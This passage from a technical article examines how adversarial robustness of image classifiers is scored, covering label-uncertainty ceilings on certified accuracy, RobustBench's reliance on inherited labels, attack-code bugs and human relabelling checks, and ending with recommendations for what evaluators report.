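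Neither 63% nor 12% estimates how the model performs on perturbed digits in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the perturbations to change the class. Random noise of the same size would probably leave most of the digits readable. Anyone who wants an average has to specify how the perturbations arise and then sample from that process.

The hand-edited digits do support a conclusion about the worst case. They were made from a random sample, so for roughly 88% of test digits, the model disagrees with people on at least one permitted perturbation. Its robust accuracy under error-region risk is therefore at most about 12%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The certified 87% is also a worst-case figure for the same model and radius, and differs only in the label it uses.

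### A ceiling from uncertain labels

Zhang and Sun derive an upper limit on certified robust accuracy from the uncertainty of the labels. If the same input can occur with two different labels, any answer is wrong for at least one of them. They first use a strict definition, under which a model is robust at an input only if its answers are right for every label that can occur there or nearby. The robust error is then at least the share of inputs with uncertain labels. For K classes, that share is at least K/(K − 1) times the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve. Their highest estimate of the Bayes error for two image datasets is 5.2%. With ten classes, that estimate implies a robust error of at least 5.8% and limits certified robust accuracy to about 94%.

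The definition is very strict, because a label that occurs one time in a thousand makes an input as uncertain as an even split does. Zhang and Sun note that the people who labelled CIFAR-10 images for CIFAR-10H disagreed about more than a third of them. If those votes were the true label distribution, no model's strict robust accuracy could exceed two thirds, even without perturbation. By comparison, the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *VanillaBench* is 99.50%.

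Standard scoring is more lenient, so Zhang and Sun also calculate a second ceiling, which gives their 67.49% for CIFAR-10. They start from the spread-out class densities described earlier, assign each point its most probable class, and then spread the result again. Every input now covered by more than one class counts as an error, and the others contribute their ordinary error.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Certified accuracy in their tests | Ceiling |
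|---|---|---|---|
| Moons (artificial, two classes) | 0.15 | 84.24% | 85.72% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 73.78% | about 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 60.12% | 67.49% |

The best published certified accuracy cited for CIFAR-10 is 62.84%, so no certified model in the comparison exceeds the ceiling. But the formula can set the ceiling too low, because it counts the perturbation twice. Suppose inputs lie on a number line, the class changes at zero, the radius is 1, and half the inputs are at 1.1 and half at −1.1. The perfect classifier is robust on all of them, since no permitted perturbation crosses zero. The formula first spreads the inputs at 1.1 over the range from 0.1 to 2.1. After the second spread, both classes reach every point between −0.9 and 0.9, so the formula counts everything from 0.1 to 0.9 as an error. That is 40% of the range, and the same happens on the other side. The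 formula therefore gives a ceiling of 60%, although the perfect classifier scores 100%.

On CIFAR-10, the density estimate matters more. A radius of 2/255 is about 0.008, so spreading twice moves any pixel by at most 0.016, far less than the gap of 0.212 that Yang and colleagues measured between differently labelled training images. Nearly all of the 32.5% error must therefore come from the probability that the density estimate places around each image.

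Test results also suggest that the 67.49% ceiling is too low. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an AutoAttack accuracy of 76.14% at 2/255 for a fairly standard network. Bartoldson and colleagues' model scores 73.71% at 8/255, a radius four times as large, and a larger radius can only lower robust accuracy. Neither figure is certified, but Zhang and Sun derive their ceiling for every classifier, with or without a proof of robustness. For the ceiling to be right, AutoAttack must have missed successful perturbations on at least 8% of the test images for the first model and 6% for the second. Uncertain labels do limit what a model can achieve, but 67.49% is not a reliable estimate of that limit.

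### What benchmarks check in 2025 and 2026

The main public leaderboard still scores by inherited labels. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, list these leaders:

| Test | Robust accuracy of the leader | Year of the leader's paper |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 73.71% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 84.97% | 2023 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 42.66% | 2023 |
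| ImageNet, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 59.68% | 2023 |

To add a model to RobustBench, a team runs AutoAttack and submits the clean and robust accuracy with details such as the architecture and the radius. The instructions include no check that the attacked images have kept their class. Teams can also submit stronger attacks that lower a model's score. An attack that lowered the score by changing the class of the images would count as much as one that exposed real mistakes.

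The number of doubtful labels is much larger than the gap between the leading models. On CIFAR-10, the top two models are 0.61 percentage points apart, or 61 images, while Bartoldson and colleagues questioned the labels of 727 images for the leader alone. *VanillaBench* gives the runner-up 75.28% instead of 73.10%, which would put it first. *VanillaBench* also argues for reporting the clean accuracy that robust models give up. The loss averages 7.59 points across the 96 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 that *VanillaBench* could match with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. This figure is useful, but it does not show whether the labels of the attacked images are still correct.

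In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) questions the scoring convention. He attacked a defence he had helped design, with perturbations of at most 8/255, and showed two of the successful results to a lecture audience. Choosing from a short list of classes, most of the audience saw the perturbed house as a road and the perturbed sea as a mountain, as the model did. An attack can therefore be scored as successful even when the model agrees with people, though two selected images and a short list of answers are weak evidence of how often this happens.

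Fort's note also documents a simpler way for labels to become wrong: a bug in the attack code. Another team had reported near-zero robust accuracy for the same defence, but their code started each round of the attack from the previous round's output, a mistake they acknowledged. The perturbation grew by about 8/255 per round, to as much as 160/255 after 20 rounds, and obscured the original image.

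Some studies now check their labels. For *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests models on gradual changes such as added snow, two people examined each of 300 randomly chosen images and found that 3 no longer showed the labelled class. The changes are not adversarial, but the sampling method is worth copying because it covers the whole benchmark, not just the images that some model got wrong. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) had six people label images under an attack that overlays geometric patterns, and their average accuracy was above 93% at every difficulty level. With 25 images per level and ten very different classes, this check would catch widespread class changes but not occasional ones. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a framework for human evaluation of attacks without a norm limit.

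Robust accuracy is not a substitute for such checks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* designed its contentious images to make four ImageNet models disagree, and it tested those four as well as the 17 models mentioned earlier. The four models' AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. For each image, people chose between the answers of two of the four models. Each choice matched one of the two, so the four models' agreement with people had to average about 50%. If robust accuracy brought a model closer to human judgement, the more robust models should have scored well above 50% and the others below it, but all four scored between 48.6% and 51.3%.

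### What an evaluator should report

1. Give the standard score with inherited labels, along with the norm, the radius, the attack and the number of test images. Other published figures use this convention, so readers need it for comparison.
2. Give the largest distance between any attacked image and its original, measured on the saved images. This would have exposed the error that Fort found.
3. Have a panel label random samples of the model's successes and of its failures, in both attacked and clean versions. Report separately how many images in each sample kept their class, changed class or became unclear, and state who the labellers were and what rule decided.
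4. Give a rescored accuracy with its margin of error. Let S and F be the shares of successes and failures on the standard test. Let k be the share of the sampled successes that kept their class, and m the share of the sampled failures on which the model's answer matches the panel's. If u_S and u_F are the unclear shares of the two samples, the rescored accuracy is

$$\frac{S\,k + F\,m}{1 - S\,u_S - F\,u_F}$$

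5. Report results on deliberate class changes separately, and describe how the images were made. Averaging them with the ordinary score would give a number that depends mainly on how many of each kind the evaluator included.
6. For a certified model, state that the certificate refers to the inherited label. Report the share of certified inputs for which a search found a class change within the radius.
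7. When comparing two models, have the same panel label the attacked images from both, without knowing which model each came from. If the margin of error on the difference includes zero, do not rank one above the other.
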